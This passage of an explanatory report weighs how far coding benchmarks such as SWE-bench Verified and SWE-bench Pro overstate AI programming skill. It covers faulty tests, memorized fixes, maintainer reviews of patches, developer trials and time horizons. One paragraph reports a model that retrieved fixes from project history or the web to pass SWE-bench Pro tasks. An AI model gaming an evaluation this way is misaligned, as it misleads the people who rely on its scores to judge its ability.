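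The opposing view is that the scores overstate the gain because the tasks are small, the answers are public and only unit tests are used to check the result. A model could score well by recalling a fix from its training data, or by writing code that passes the tests but that no maintainer would accept. Both views could be partly right. The disagreement is about how much of the gain remains when tasks are larger, the code is unfamiliar and a person judges the work.

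### Small tasks and faulty tests

Most of the fixes are very short. The developer's own fix changed an average of five lines in tasks rated at under 15 minutes and 50 lines in tasks rated at one to four hours. Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes and 9% as feature requests. Nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. A high score is therefore good evidence of skill at short fixes in a few famous Python projects, but weaker evidence of skill at other work.

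The time ratings may be too low for anyone new to the code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had engineers attempt four tasks rated at under 15 minutes. The tasks took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

Some tasks are also defective. Brand and Denain checked by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved, and found 14 with unclear descriptions or overly strict tests. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two systems solved gives 10%. They estimated an error rate of 5–10%. Epoch AI still gives that estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

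OpenAI helped to create the Verified set, and its own audit found more faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description never specified. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function by a name that the description doesn't give, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

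Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI didn't audit 362 of its 500 tasks. Brand and Denain found faults in 35% of the hard tasks they checked, while OpenAI found faults in 59% of the tasks it audited, so the two teams probably differed in how strictly or thoroughly they judged the tests.

Tests that reject working fixes make scores too low, so if this were the only problem, models would be better than their scores indicate. But if all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, scores should have stalled at about 84%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Someone may have repaired the tasks in the meantime, or some may have been easier than the engineers thought, since a model can sometimes guess a function's name from the surrounding code. The models may also have seen the answers.

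### How much models remembered

OpenAI found direct evidence of contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task required an option called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of Django introduced that option.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, looking for details they could only have memorized. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure its prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced even the line numbers of the change when given little more than a task's identification code.

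OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks the models remembered, so it is hard to say how many points memory added to their scores. The 31 "almost impossible" tasks are worth 6.2 points, but that is only a rough guide, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them without relying on memory, and memory may also have helped it on easier tasks.

Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The issues are old enough that the models of 2023 had probably trained on many of the same public fixes, yet they scored below 5%. Newer models may have memorized more of their training data, but they also have to find the right file in a large project and produce a patch that runs.

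OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. It had a commercial reason to discredit a benchmark that Anthropic's models had usually led, but Anthropic has also acknowledged signs of memorization. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a footnote in the Claude Opus 4.7 release, in which Anthropic says that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in several versions of SWE-bench.

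### Patches that maintainers would accept

Real projects can reject a patch even if it passes the tests. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the Verified tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged into their code. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI.

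The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though their projects had already merged every one. Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR treats 68% as the ceiling. METR's averages imply that maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, which is 55% of the human rate. METR concludes from this that maintainers would reject roughly half of passing AI patches, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

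Some rejected patches didn't fix the bug, and others broke code elsewhere. The rest were poorly written, for example too wordy or out of line with the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also didn't fix the bug. On many tasks where earlier patches had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models by this standard.

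METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the AI patches, but they may have recognised some of the human fixes, which could have helped the human patches.

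The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 55% may not apply to the 97% of 2026. There is also no good evidence on whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but that difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at release.

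METR also found only one task in 27 where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would have accepted. This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 59%, because OpenAI's engineers checked whether the tests could reject a correct fix, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches and could turn one down for poor quality even if it worked.

### Newer and larger tests

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a test from the company Scale AI, as a replacement. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's page *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Top scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

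OpenAI retracted the recommendation in July 2026, less than five months after making it. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher found 200 of them broken, while engineers, working five to a task, found 249. Not all the faults lower scores. The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

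Some models had also been looking up the answers. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. In 63% of its successes, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from the project's later history or the web. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Successes that used retrieval had accounted for about 55 points, but the model lost only 14, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks unaided. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro over copied solutions.

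Scores also rose quickly on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has a different design. In the 2026 AI Index, its top score went from 20% to 77.3% in a year, a rise that is hard to explain by memory of old GitHub fixes. Vibe Code Bench, which requires building a whole web application, was harder. Stanford HAI gives its top score as 56.5% in the text and 57.57% in the chart, at least 19 points below the best SWE-bench Verified score in the same edition.

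Top scores have carried over to new tasks much less well than the upward trend has. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for the benchmark, so the models could not have memorized an existing public fix. The tasks cover 87 open-source projects and 11 languages, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. With partial credit included, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts.

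Pigott chose the final tasks because current models found them difficult, so a score of 67% doesn't mean that models fail a third of large programming jobs. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, nearly 21 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Slightly earlier versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, were only two points apart on SWE-bench Verified, so models that look almost equal on short repairs can evidently differ a great deal on longer tasks.

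Private code may be harder still. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. But the test had only ten tasks, and the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from unfamiliar code and how much from harder work.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Top score | Date or source of score |
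|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairs and features in four languages | 87.1%, or 73.0% with answers blocked | June 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work at the command line | 77.3% | 2026 AI Index |
| Vibe Code Bench | Whole web applications | 56.5% or 57.57% | 2026 AI Index |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Large changes to unfamiliar open-source code | 67.3%, with partial credit | November 2026 |
| Real-SWE | Changes to private company code | 38.8% | September 2026 |

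### Developers with and without AI

Benchmarks leave out the programmer, who has to explain the task, check the result and often repair it. METR tested the effect of this work in a randomised trial in early 2025. As Willison described it at the time, 16 experienced developers worked on tasks from their own open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

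The result surprised many people, including METR, because the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of the Verified tasks. It is less surprising if maintainers would have rejected about half of those solutions. The result is now historical because it concerns early-2025 tools.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the ten developers from the first trial now worked 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers worked an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, so both intervals include zero.

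METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. The study therefore left out many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task took.

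Later evidence suggests larger gains but measures them less directly. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong such estimates had been before, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this increase would more than double a researcher's output if each line were as useful and as concise as before. That is a big assumption because AI can easily write more code than a job needs. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

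### How long a task models can finish

METR also measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is the time a human expert would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project.

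A model with a time horizon of two hours may always solve some two-hour tasks and never solve others, rather than succeed half the time on each. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's time-horizon estimates rose so fast that it ran short of long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The confidence interval for the second estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest would take (METR, 2026).

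Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November 2026 and added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, or about 11 months. That fits the time between Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and the models of autumn 2026, although the task sets differ.

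Gains on these longer tasks are stronger evidence of progress than the rise in SWE-bench scores. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks fall in or near the range of 2 to 30 minutes. This may be one reason scores on that benchmark rose so quickly, since a model that could manage the shortest repairs was already close to managing most of the others.

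METR's tasks still have clear instructions, and a computer can check the answers to most of them. Models did worse when METR added work that depends on judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which is more research than software development. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of its employees.
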